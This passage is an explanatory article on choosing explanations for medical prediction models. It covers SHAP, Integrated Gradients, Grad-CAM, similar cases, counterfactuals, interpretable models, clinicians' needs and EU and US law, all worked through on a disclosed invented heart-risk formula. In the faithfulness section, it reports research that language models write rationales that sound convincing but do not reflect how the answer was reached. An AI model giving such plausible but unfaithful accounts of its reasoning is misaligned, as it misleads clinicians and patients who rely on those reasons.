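# Choosing an explanation for medical AI: feature attributions, examples and interpretable models for clinicians and patients

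## The forms of explanation and an example patient

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that let people see what led an AI system to its output. In medicine, that system is usually a prediction model, a program that takes data about a patient, such as age, laboratory values or an X-ray image, and returns the probability of a disease or a future event. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Some prediction models are short formulas that fit on a card. Others are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and even their developers cannot follow by eye how a patient's data led to a probability. People in the field call such a model a black box.

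Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in practice in late 2024. A physician cannot tell from a model's accuracy alone whether to act on a given output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can score well on past X-rays but miss the collapsed lung in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. An explanation that marked the drain as the decisive part of the image would have exposed the fault.

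### An invented patient and risk model

The patient and the risk model below are fictional. Nobody estimated the numbers from data, and nobody should use them for care. They allow a comparison of the different forms of explanation on the same case. The model gives the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from age in years, systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings, in mmHg) and smoking:

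z = −9 + 0.07 × age + 0.02 × systolic pressure + 0.7 if the patient smokes

The result z is the log-odds of the event, or the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean a lower chance. A model can add up separate contributions on this scale without the risk falling below 0% or rising above 100%. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns log-odds back into a risk.

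The patient is 60, has a systolic pressure of 150 and smokes. That gives z = −9 + 4.2 + 3.0 + 0.7 = −1.1, a risk of 25%. The clinic offers preventive treatment at a risk of 20% or more, so this patient qualifies.

| | Age | Systolic pressure | Smoking | Log-odds z | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 60 | 150 | yes | −1.1 | 25% |
| The average patient | 50 | 130 | 20% smoke | −2.76 | 6% |
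| Treatment threshold | | | | −1.39 | 20% |

The average patient is a hypothetical reference point, with a smoking value of one-fifth that no real patient could have. The 6% is the model's output for average inputs, not the average of everybody's risks.

Because anyone can read this formula, it is a convenient test case. One can treat the model as a black box, apply a method designed for black boxes, and compare the result with the formula.

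### Attributions, examples and readable models

A feature attribution scores each input by how much it pushed a particular prediction up or down. For the invented patient, the output might read, "Compared with the average patient, age raised the risk most, then smoking, then blood pressure." For a medical image, software usually draws the scores over the image in colour, as a heat map. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found attributions in most of the user studies they reviewed (58 of 82), and 36 of those 58 showed participants no other kind of explanation. The review's search ended in May 2024, so it doesn't cover more recent experiments with language models.

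Example-based explanations use cases to explain a model's result. In similar-case retrieval, software finds the stored patients closest to the current one by some distance measure: "A 62-year-old smoker with a pressure of 148 had a stroke seven years after the same check-up." A prototype is a typical case, or in imaging a typical part of an image, that represents a class such as "malignant". Many researchers also count counterfactuals as example-based explanations. A counterfactual is a changed version of the patient's data that would change the model's result: "If this patient did not smoke, the model would put the risk at 14%, below the treatment threshold."

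A model-based explanation comes directly from a model simple enough to read, such as a points score, a short list of rules or an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input. The invented formula is one such model and gives the explanation "Each year of age adds 0.07 to the log-odds, and smoking adds 0.7."

This last kind of explanation is built in (also called "ante-hoc" or "intrinsic"), because the explanation and the model are the same thing. Software computes a post-hoc explanation after training, for a model that people cannot read. Attributions and counterfactuals are mostly post-hoc, and many of the methods behind them are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any type of model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted 51 studies that used post-hoc methods and 23 that drew the explanation from the model itself.

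Researchers now compare these families with a fourth form, the written rationale, which justifies a prediction in plain language, such as "This patient's risk is high because years of smoking and raised blood pressure have damaged the arteries." Language models now usually write these rationales. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the older forms in two experiments. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanoma or harmless. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph. Each participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written rationale. GPT-4V, an early language model that accepts images, wrote the rationales to justify predictions made by a separate image classifier.

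### Where classifications differ

Researchers classify these forms differently, and the same word can mean different things in two reviews. Brown and colleagues treat counterfactuals as a separate type from attributions and rules. The imaging review puts them under example-based explanations and adds that its categories overlap. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treat counterfactuals as a separate type when they sort studies by the content of the explanation, but as "example-based" when they sort by method. Their count of 14 example-based studies follows the first scheme, so it leaves out the 8 studies with counterfactuals, except where a study used both. Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, a survey of 42 interfaces, use "prototypes" to mean real patients who resemble the current one, so their term refers to similar-case retrieval.

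A counterfactual supports different conclusions from a similar past case, because it shows only another output of the model, not what happened to a real patient. If the model has the effect of smoking wrong, the 14% is wrong too. There is still some reason to group counterfactuals with examples, since both put a second patient record next to the first, and the method that Brown and colleagues used assembles its counterfactuals from values in real patients' records.

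The label "rule-based" needs the most care because, as Cálem and colleagues point out, the rules may be the prediction model itself, or a second algorithm may have learned them to approximate a black box. Brown and colleagues' study uses the second kind, which is a post-hoc explanation. They trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions, with 55 kinds of input, to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For one test patient, a method called Anchors produced a rule with four conditions: lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21%, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, each at a stated hour. While those conditions hold, changes to the other inputs are unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5% of risk. The rule describes how the network behaves around this one patient and is not part of the network itself.

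In the usability study *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), the physicians unanimously wanted the interface to leave out rules that only approximated the system. They feared that less experienced colleagues would learn clinically unvalidated relationships from them, and one wrote "False security." Much of this objection no longer applies when the rules are the model, because the reader can then see the whole model. Both kinds of rules still need clinical validation.

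An explanation's content is also separate from its format. A program can fill a sentence template with attribution scores, but the result is still an attribution. A written rationale, as the term is used here, is different because the language model determines the reasons as well as the wording.

### One patient or the whole model

A local explanation describes why the model made its prediction for one patient, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all patients. *Before the Clinic* (2025) describes the local explanation as what drove this patient's risk score and the global one as what generally matters. It cites earlier research in which clinicians expected to see both.

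In the invented model, smoking adds 0.7 to anybody's log-odds. This is the global statement about smoking, but its local effect on risk depends on the patient. Smoking raises the 60-year-old patient's risk from 14% to 25%, and that of a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 130 from 5% to 10%. A clinician who knows only the global statement would have to do the arithmetic to see that smoking alone moves the 60-year-old across the treatment threshold.

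*Clinicians' Voice* (2024) notes that a readable model supplies both local and global explanations, because its users can trace any prediction back through the model. For a black box, developers usually start with local explanations and build a global one by collecting attributions over many patients. Research has concentrated on explanations for single patients. Of the 82 studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, 69 tested only local explanations, four tested only global ones, and nine tested both.

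### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out these terms for language software and warned against confusing them. Medical writers have since adopted the distinction.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible to a clinician, or the reverse. A heat map that highlights the chest drain is faithful to a model that relies on the drain, though a radiologist will find it absurd. It is useful because it exposes a fault in the model. The sample rationale about damaged arteries is plausible but unfaithful. It reads like something a doctor would say, but the invented formula has no input for arteries, and it includes only whether the patient smokes, not for how many years. The imaging review treats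 this second failure as more worrying, since nobody can tell a plausible but unfaithful explanation from a faithful one by looking at it. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee good medicine. A clinician would want to see a faithful explanation of a bad model because it reproduces the model's mistakes.

Written rationales are the most obvious concern. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a 2024 paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, argued that training favours convincing reasons over accurate ones.

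The paper claims that the way developers train language models rewards reasons that convince people, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. The results of a feasibility study, *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), are consistent with that concern. A language model wrote short explanations of why a separate model had predicted death or survival in intensive care. The explanations usually had the direction of risk right, but they agreed only modestly with the attributions from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among its inputs. When the researchers used a fixed sequence of steps that tied the text to clinical guidelines, the explanations became more specific to the patient and better grounded in the guidelines, but agreed with SHAP even less.

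This evidence is indirect, because SHAP is itself a post-hoc method and the researchers used rules of thumb to match phrases in the text to model inputs. Every measurement of faithfulness in a black box has some weakness like this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, explains that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies whose assumptions differ and whose results vary with the task and the model. By contrast, a reader can check an explanation of the invented formula against the formula itself.

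### Two jobs for an explanation

A clinician and a patient need different things from an explanation of the same 25%. The clinician has to validate a recommendation, or decide whether to follow it for this patient. They may need to check whether the blood pressure of 150 was typical or a nurse took it while the patient was in pain, and whether the patient has a family history of early heart disease, which the formula ignores. The explanation helps if it leads the clinician to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones. Following a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

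To understand the recommendation, the patient has to know what a risk of 25% means, why the clinic is offering treatment, and which inputs a person could change. Patients can correct a wrong entry about their smoking, but most have no estimate of their own to compare with the model's. Orson Xu, lead author of the dermatology experiments, told the MIT writer Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion in the first place. Faithfulness therefore matters for both. An unfaithful explanation can hide an error that the clinician's check should find, and the patient has little means of noticing that anything is missing.

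Designers of clinical software already treat clinicians and patients as separate audiences. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and left out patient-facing systems because their design objectives were so different. Cálem and colleagues also excluded papers on non-experts. As a result, there is less evidence about patients. In 75 of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, most participants had medical training, and only three examined how people who had lived with a particular health condition dealt with the explanations.

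## Deciding what the explanation is for

A developer explaining a medical AI's results should first write down who will read the explanation, what that person decides next, how long they have, and what they can check it against. For the invented patient, the reader might be a general practitioner with ten minutes to decide whether to offer preventive treatment. The doctor can measure the blood pressure again and ask about smoking. If a second reading gives 130 instead of 150, the model's risk estimate falls from 25% to 18%, below the treatment threshold. A useful explanation would show how much the result depends on that one reading. The patient, who has to decide whether to accept the treatment, can think it over at home but has little to check the result against.

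### Reader, time and means of checking

Clinicians on the same ward can need different explanations. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* describes focus groups with 21 staff of a paediatric intensive care unit, who discussed a model that predicts death in hospital. Physicians wanted to understand the patient's state so that they could decide whom to see first and what to worry about. Nurses wanted information they could act on, such as an alert to an important change or a reason to call a physician. Both groups disliked results that did not reflect the clinical situation. For example, a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness, can raise the predicted risk, but it means little if the patient is sedated.

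*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* found a similar split between four physicians and four nurses. The nurses understood the feature attributions but doubted they would use them at work. They preferred the first screen, which showed only how certain the system was and whether any input looked unusual. The physicians also valued the detail on the second screen. Profession may not fully explain the difference, since all four physicians came from a research group involved in the project.

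Clinicians sometimes lack the time to use an explanation they would otherwise understand. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed the design of a warning system in a Swiss neurological intensive care unit. The system predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to parts of the brain that can follow a bleed. One attending physician reported needing to see "within minutes" whether a raised score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan. Another said "I am not a mathematician" when dismissing a chart the developers had added to show how each laboratory value contributed to the risk over time.

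The easiest item to forget is how the user will check the AI's output. Sleep technicians follow standard manuals to label each stretch of a night's recording with a sleep stage. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, eight of ten technicians wanted the software to point to the brain-wave patterns that those manuals use. They said that without this, reviewing the software's labels was no different from labeling the night from scratch.

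Some readers check a prediction against their own judgement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 months spent with a Norwegian team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team tried several methods for explaining the model, and none satisfied the clinicians. A simple graph of the predictions worked better, because the clinicians could compare it with what they had seen in the child. This is evidence about trust more than about decisions, because the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further care. The study was also small, with only three clinicians and nine infants.

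### Which form can answer which question

After writing down these entries, the developer can turn them into the questions a reader would ask while looking at the screen. The table matches these questions to the forms of explanation.

| The reader's question | Form that can answer it | Answer for the invented patient | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What drives this result?" | Feature attribution, or a readable model | Age raised the risk most, then smoking, then blood pressure | Whether these inputs cause the disease |
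| "Is this alert wrong?" | None alone; an attribution or a readable model shows which inputs to check | The result depends partly on a pressure of 150, so measure it again | Anything the model leaves out, such as family history |
| "What can I change?" | Counterfactual, limited to inputs a person can change | The same patient as a non-smoker would get 14% | How far the risk would really fall after quitting |
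| "Have you seen patients like me?" | Similar-case retrieval | A 62-year-old smoker with a pressure of 148 had a stroke after seven years | How many similar patients stayed well |
| "What does a typical case look like?" | Prototype | A typical high-risk patient is an older smoker with raised blood pressure | Why this patient differs from the typical one |
| "How does the model treat everyone?" | Readable model | Each year of age adds 0.07 to the log-odds | Whether that rule is medically right |
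| "Can you put it in plain words?" | Written rationale | Smoking and raised blood pressure have damaged the arteries | Whether the model used those reasons |
| "Does the model work for patients like this one?" | None; this takes validation data | How often predictions near 25% came true in similar patients | Whether this patient is an exception |

These matches are based on what each form of explanation contains, and a reader may still misread a well-matched explanation. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) proposes a similar scheme that matches explanations to the clinical task and the type of data, with time pressure and expertise as further conditions. It presents these matches as hypotheses for future studies to test.

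"What can I change?" is the riskiest question to answer from a model alone. A physician in the Swiss unit asked whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that their model could not answer this, because it had learned only which inputs and outcomes occur together. Entering a lower value for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, might lower the score, but improving a patient's kidney function would not necessarily protect the brain. The 14% for the invented patient has the same weakness. A person who stops smoking at 60 still has decades of smoking behind them, so the doctor needs evidence from studies of people who quit.

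*What Clinicians Want* (2019) reports early interviews about explanations for clinical AI. According to the summary in *Clinicians' Voice*, the ten clinicians interviewed found examples of similar cases less helpful than attributions, because the choice of cases depends on how the software defines similarity, and patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. To illustrate the second objection, suppose the invented model's 25% is correct and the software finds four patients with identical values. On average, three of them will have had no heart attack or stroke, so showing only a patient who had a stroke could badly mislead the reader. The outcomes of a hundred such patients would be far more informative.

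*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) is more favourable to past cases as explanations. Its 32 participants were mostly nurses, and the researchers concluded that showing past cases resembles how practitioners draw on experience and supplies evidence that a written rationale lacks. Both findings can hold, because evidence can feel natural to clinicians and still lead them to a wrong estimate.

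### What clinicians ask for besides reasons

In interviews, clinicians often ask for information about the model as a whole. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the developers had trained the model on and which they had excluded. One asked whether a model built on patients with N1 cancer would also suit a patient with N2 cancer, a later stage of spread to the lymph nodes. In *Clinicians' Voice*, five of the 11 clinicians brought up training data, validation or similar background without being asked.

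An explanation of a single prediction cannot supply this information. Mingels and colleagues cite a breast cancer tool that estimates the risk of the cancer returning after curative treatment. People had used it to guide the choice of the first treatment, and the resulting advice was inadequate. A perfectly faithful attribution for each patient would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake was in how people used the tool.

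The clinicians also wanted performance figures relevant to their decisions. Developers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms. For the invented model, a doctor would want to know how many patients above the 20% threshold went on to have a heart attack or stroke, and how many below it did.

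Some AI experts suggested that the software should refuse to make predictions for patients outside its scope, but several clinicians wanted to make that judgement themselves, and they expected colleagues to ignore pop-up warnings. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same 16 interviews, shows why a model's limits matter. One clinician would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. If the doctor did this with the invented patient and entered 50 instead of 60, the predicted risk would drop from 25% to 14% and the patient would no longer qualify for treatment. The formula has no input for fitness, and nobody has tested whether ten years is the right correction. The model's instructions should state whether such adjustments are safe.

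The second analysis also found that clinicians put more weight on how to interpret and act on an output than on the model's inner workings. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) still found explanations of single predictions helpful for trust, especially when the reasons agreed with their own knowledge, though such agreement shows only that the reasons are plausible.

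### When no explanation is needed

Some outputs need no explanation because the reader can check them directly. If software measures a tumour's diameter on a scan, a radiologist can measure it again on the same image, and a list of influential pixels would add nothing. An interviewee in *Clinicians' Voice* said that most AI products in radiology do narrow jobs such as outlining or measuring. About a third of those asked compared their trust in a certified device to their trust in laboratory equipment, which they use without knowing exactly how it works. A predicted ten-year risk is harder to trust in this way because, although validation can show that the model is right on average, the doctor cannot wait ten years to check this patient's result.

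Clinicians also have less need for explanations when the stakes are low or the situation is familiar. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive care clinicians, who often saw no need for explanations when allocating beds or ordering routine blood tests. They wanted more explanation for complex patients and for junior staff. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and most were untroubled when two attribution methods gave different reasons for the same alert. But every alert they saw was correct, so the study could not test whether they would have needed the reasons to recognise a false one.

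*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* found similar views about software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most clinicians did not mind how the software reached its answer as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, and they had no time to study its reasons in an emergency. A few wanted explanations to learn the software's weaknesses.

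*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of earlier interview research, reports that clinicians saw explanation as crucial when they disagreed with the AI and became frustrated without it. A designer can therefore keep the explanation off the main screen and make it available for disagreements. Even when a product will show its users no explanations, developers need them during testing to find faults such as the reliance on chest drains.

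### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and override the system. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, expects many medical AI systems to be classed as high-risk, particularly those that count as medical devices.

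Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to explanation. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those used for emergency triage and for deciding eligibility for public healthcare, although Ankolekar describes it as a duty for high-risk systems in general. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

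The dates when these obligations take effect are less settled than their wording. Ankolekar, writing in March 2026, describes obligations that phase in through 2027. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed delaying them for high-risk systems, until as late as August 2028 for medical devices, so a developer should check which date is in force.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar notes that most clinical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision. The human oversight that protects patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what the rule requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit check. It held that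 providing a complex formula is not enough, but that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result could be. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, though the court did not make it compulsory.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. A doctor could review the invented formula with a calculator. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, and it does not give patients a right to an explanation.

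None of these laws requires attributions, examples, counterfactuals or a readable model. The regulators at the workshops for *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* mainly wanted to know that clinicians could use the explanations safely and effectively. They showed little interest in how a model had reached a particular decision.

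## Feature attributions: how they are computed and read

For patient records, the usual attribution method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models that predict surgical outcomes, found that only 56 studies (29.5%) used any explanation method, most often SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes SHAP as the dominant method in anaesthesia research too. Integrated Gradients works on many kinds of neural networks, and Grad-CAM produces heat maps for networks that process images.

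### SHAP

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The software starts from the model's output for a baseline, such as the average patient, then fills in the real patient's values one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. A value's effect can depend on which values were filled in before it, so SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders.

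For the invented patient, the baseline risk is 6%. Adding smoking first raises the risk to 10%, an increase of 4.0 percentage points. Adding it last, after age and blood pressure, raises the risk from 16% to 25%, or 9.0 points. The three inputs can be added in six orders. Smoking comes first in two of them and last in two, and in the other two it adds 6.9 points (after age) or 5.6 points (after blood pressure). Smoking's score is the average over all six orders, 6.4 points. The same calculation gives 8.0 points for age and 4.6 for blood pressure. The three scores add up to 19 points, the difference between the 6% baseline and the 25% risk with all three inputs.

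For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the size of S. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The second bracket is the change in that output when input i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. With three inputs, that share is one-third for the empty group, one-sixth for each group of one, and one-third for the group of two.

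Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula meets all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

On the log-odds scale the order makes no difference, because the invented model simply adds its inputs together. The formula then shrinks to the model's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average:

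- Age: 0.07 × (60 − 50) = +0.70
- Smoking: 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.56
- Systolic pressure: 0.02 × (150 − 130) = +0.40

These sum to 1.66, which takes the log-odds from −2.76 for the average patient to −1.10 for this one.

The percentages above used a single average patient as the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that for models that do not simply add their inputs, the software should compare the patient with many real people, one at a time, and average the results. They also note that people without technical training often find probabilities easier than log-odds. A patient is more likely to understand "6 percentage points" than "+0.56", so the designer should choose a scale that suits the reader and print it next to the scores.

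Calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every possible group of inputs. Three inputs form eight groups, but the 55 kinds of input in Brown and colleagues' hospital model would form about 36 quadrillion. In practice, software estimates the scores from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

LIME, a slightly older method that also works on any model, fits a simple model around a single prediction (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the black box on each. It then fits an additive formula to the results, with the copies closest to the real patient counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's rule-of-thumb settings can give scores that do not add up to the prediction.

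### Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. Software can compute gradients quickly for a neural network, but as attributions they miss an input's contribution when the output has leveled off. Suppose a network's predicted risk rises with lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, up to a value of 4 and then stays flat. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a slight change in lactate doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero even though the high lactate raised the predicted risk.

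Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the patient:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, x is the patient's data and x′ is the baseline. As α runs from 0 to 1, every input moves in a straight line from its baseline value to the patient's value. For the invented patient, the halfway point is a 55-year-old with a pressure of 140 and a smoking value of 0.6. The software records the gradients at each step, averages them for each input, and multiplies each average by the total change in that input to get its score. The scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the patient and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 runs of the network for each explanation.

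In the invented model, the gradients on the log-odds scale equal the weights, so the scores are the same as SHAP's. On the percentage scale, the two methods' scores agree to one decimal place.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley formula can disagree when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs go from baseline values of 0 and 0 to actual values of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley formula gives each input half, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their baseline values. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective."

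Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They argue that there is usually no answer to which method is correct, because each defines importance differently. A developer should therefore choose the method in advance and name it, rather than run several and keep the one that looks best.

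### Grad-CAM

Most heat maps in medical imaging research come from convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to larger structures. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer:

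1. The software takes the network's score for one class, such as "pneumonia".
2. For each feature map, it computes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients. The average is the map's weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

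As a formula, with Aₖ for the feature maps and wₖ for their weights, the heat map is max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).

Suppose one feature map has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.8 in an upper corner of an X-ray, where someone has printed a letter. Another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.6 over the lower lung. If no other map contributes in either place, the corner gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the lung gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the heatmap highlights the corner.

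The map is coarse because these networks shrink the grid as the image passes through them. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had only 14 × 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide. The software smooths the colours when it stretches the grid, which can make the map look more precise than it is. Standard Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so the map leaves out what counted against a diagnosis, which clinicians often want to know.

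### Compared with whom?

The invented patient's largest score depends on the baseline. The table shows each feature's contribution to the log-odds, measured against three baselines. One of these, the average 60-year-old, has the same blood pressure and smoking value as the average patient.

| | Average patient | Average 60-year-old | 60-year-old smoker with a pressure of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at the baseline | 6% | 11% | 20% |
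| Age | +0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking | +0.56 | +0.56 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Sum | +1.66 | +0.96 | +0.28 |
| This patient's risk | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Age, smoking and blood pressure each rank first in one of the three columns. All three columns are correct, but one explains why this patient's risk is higher than most people's, another why it is higher than that of others the same age, and the third why it is above the treatment threshold. The statement "age raised the risk most" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the comparison.

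Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a neural network that used US health survey data to predict death within 15 years. When they explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man by comparing him with the general population, his age and sex contributed most. Compared with other older men, his sex contributed nothing, his age contributed less, and his physical activity contributed much more, because he was active for his age. The researchers advise choosing baselines by characteristics that people cannot change, such as age and sex.

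A general average is harder to defend in a clinic. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the average patient in the data may not represent a typical case. In the invented example, the average patient has a smoking value of one-fifth, which no real patient could have. But with a baseline matched on age, a doctor who sees only "smoking, then blood pressure" may not notice that the patient's age accounts for much of the 25% risk. Printing the baseline risk helps: "An average 60-year-old has a risk of 11%. Smoking and blood pressure raise this patient's to 25%."

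Attributions also depend on which people are in the background sample. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* tested this for a bedside system by drawing the sample ten times at each of several sizes and comparing the five top-ranked inputs. The lists overlapped by 78% on average with 25 stretches of patient data and by 87% with 100, so roughly one in eight of the top-ranked inputs still changed between draws at the larger size.

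### Baselines for medical images

An "average" X-ray is harder to define, so developers often use a black image, a blurred image or random noise as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* why these baselines can fail in medicine. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the disease shows up as a dark area, as a collapsed lung can, a black baseline makes that difference almost zero, so the diseased area gets almost no score.

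Their alternative is a healthy version of the same patient's image, produced by a generative model. The path then runs from a plausible healthy image to the diseased one, and the parts that do not differ get zero attribution. They tested it on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and oesophageal pressure recordings, in which experts had outlined the diseased region. Compared with a black baseline, it reduced the share of the attribution outside the outline from 85% to 72% on the pressure recordings, from 92% to 85% on the X-rays and from 65% to 60% on the brain scans.

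The improvement was consistent but modest, since most of the attribution still fell outside the outline in all three datasets. Overlap with an expert's outline also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a faithful map should highlight areas outside the diseased region if the network relied on them. The generated image adds another assumption, because the explanation now depends on a second model's estimate of what this patient would look like if healthy.

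*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) instead proposes baselines at the boundary where a network switches from one class to the other, within the region where real data lie. The last column of the table shows a simple version, with the 20% treatment threshold as the boundary.

Users need to know which baseline an attribution uses. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. On a clinical screen, one line such as "compared with healthy people aged 55 to 65" would cover the most important assumption, the baseline.

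### When inputs overlap

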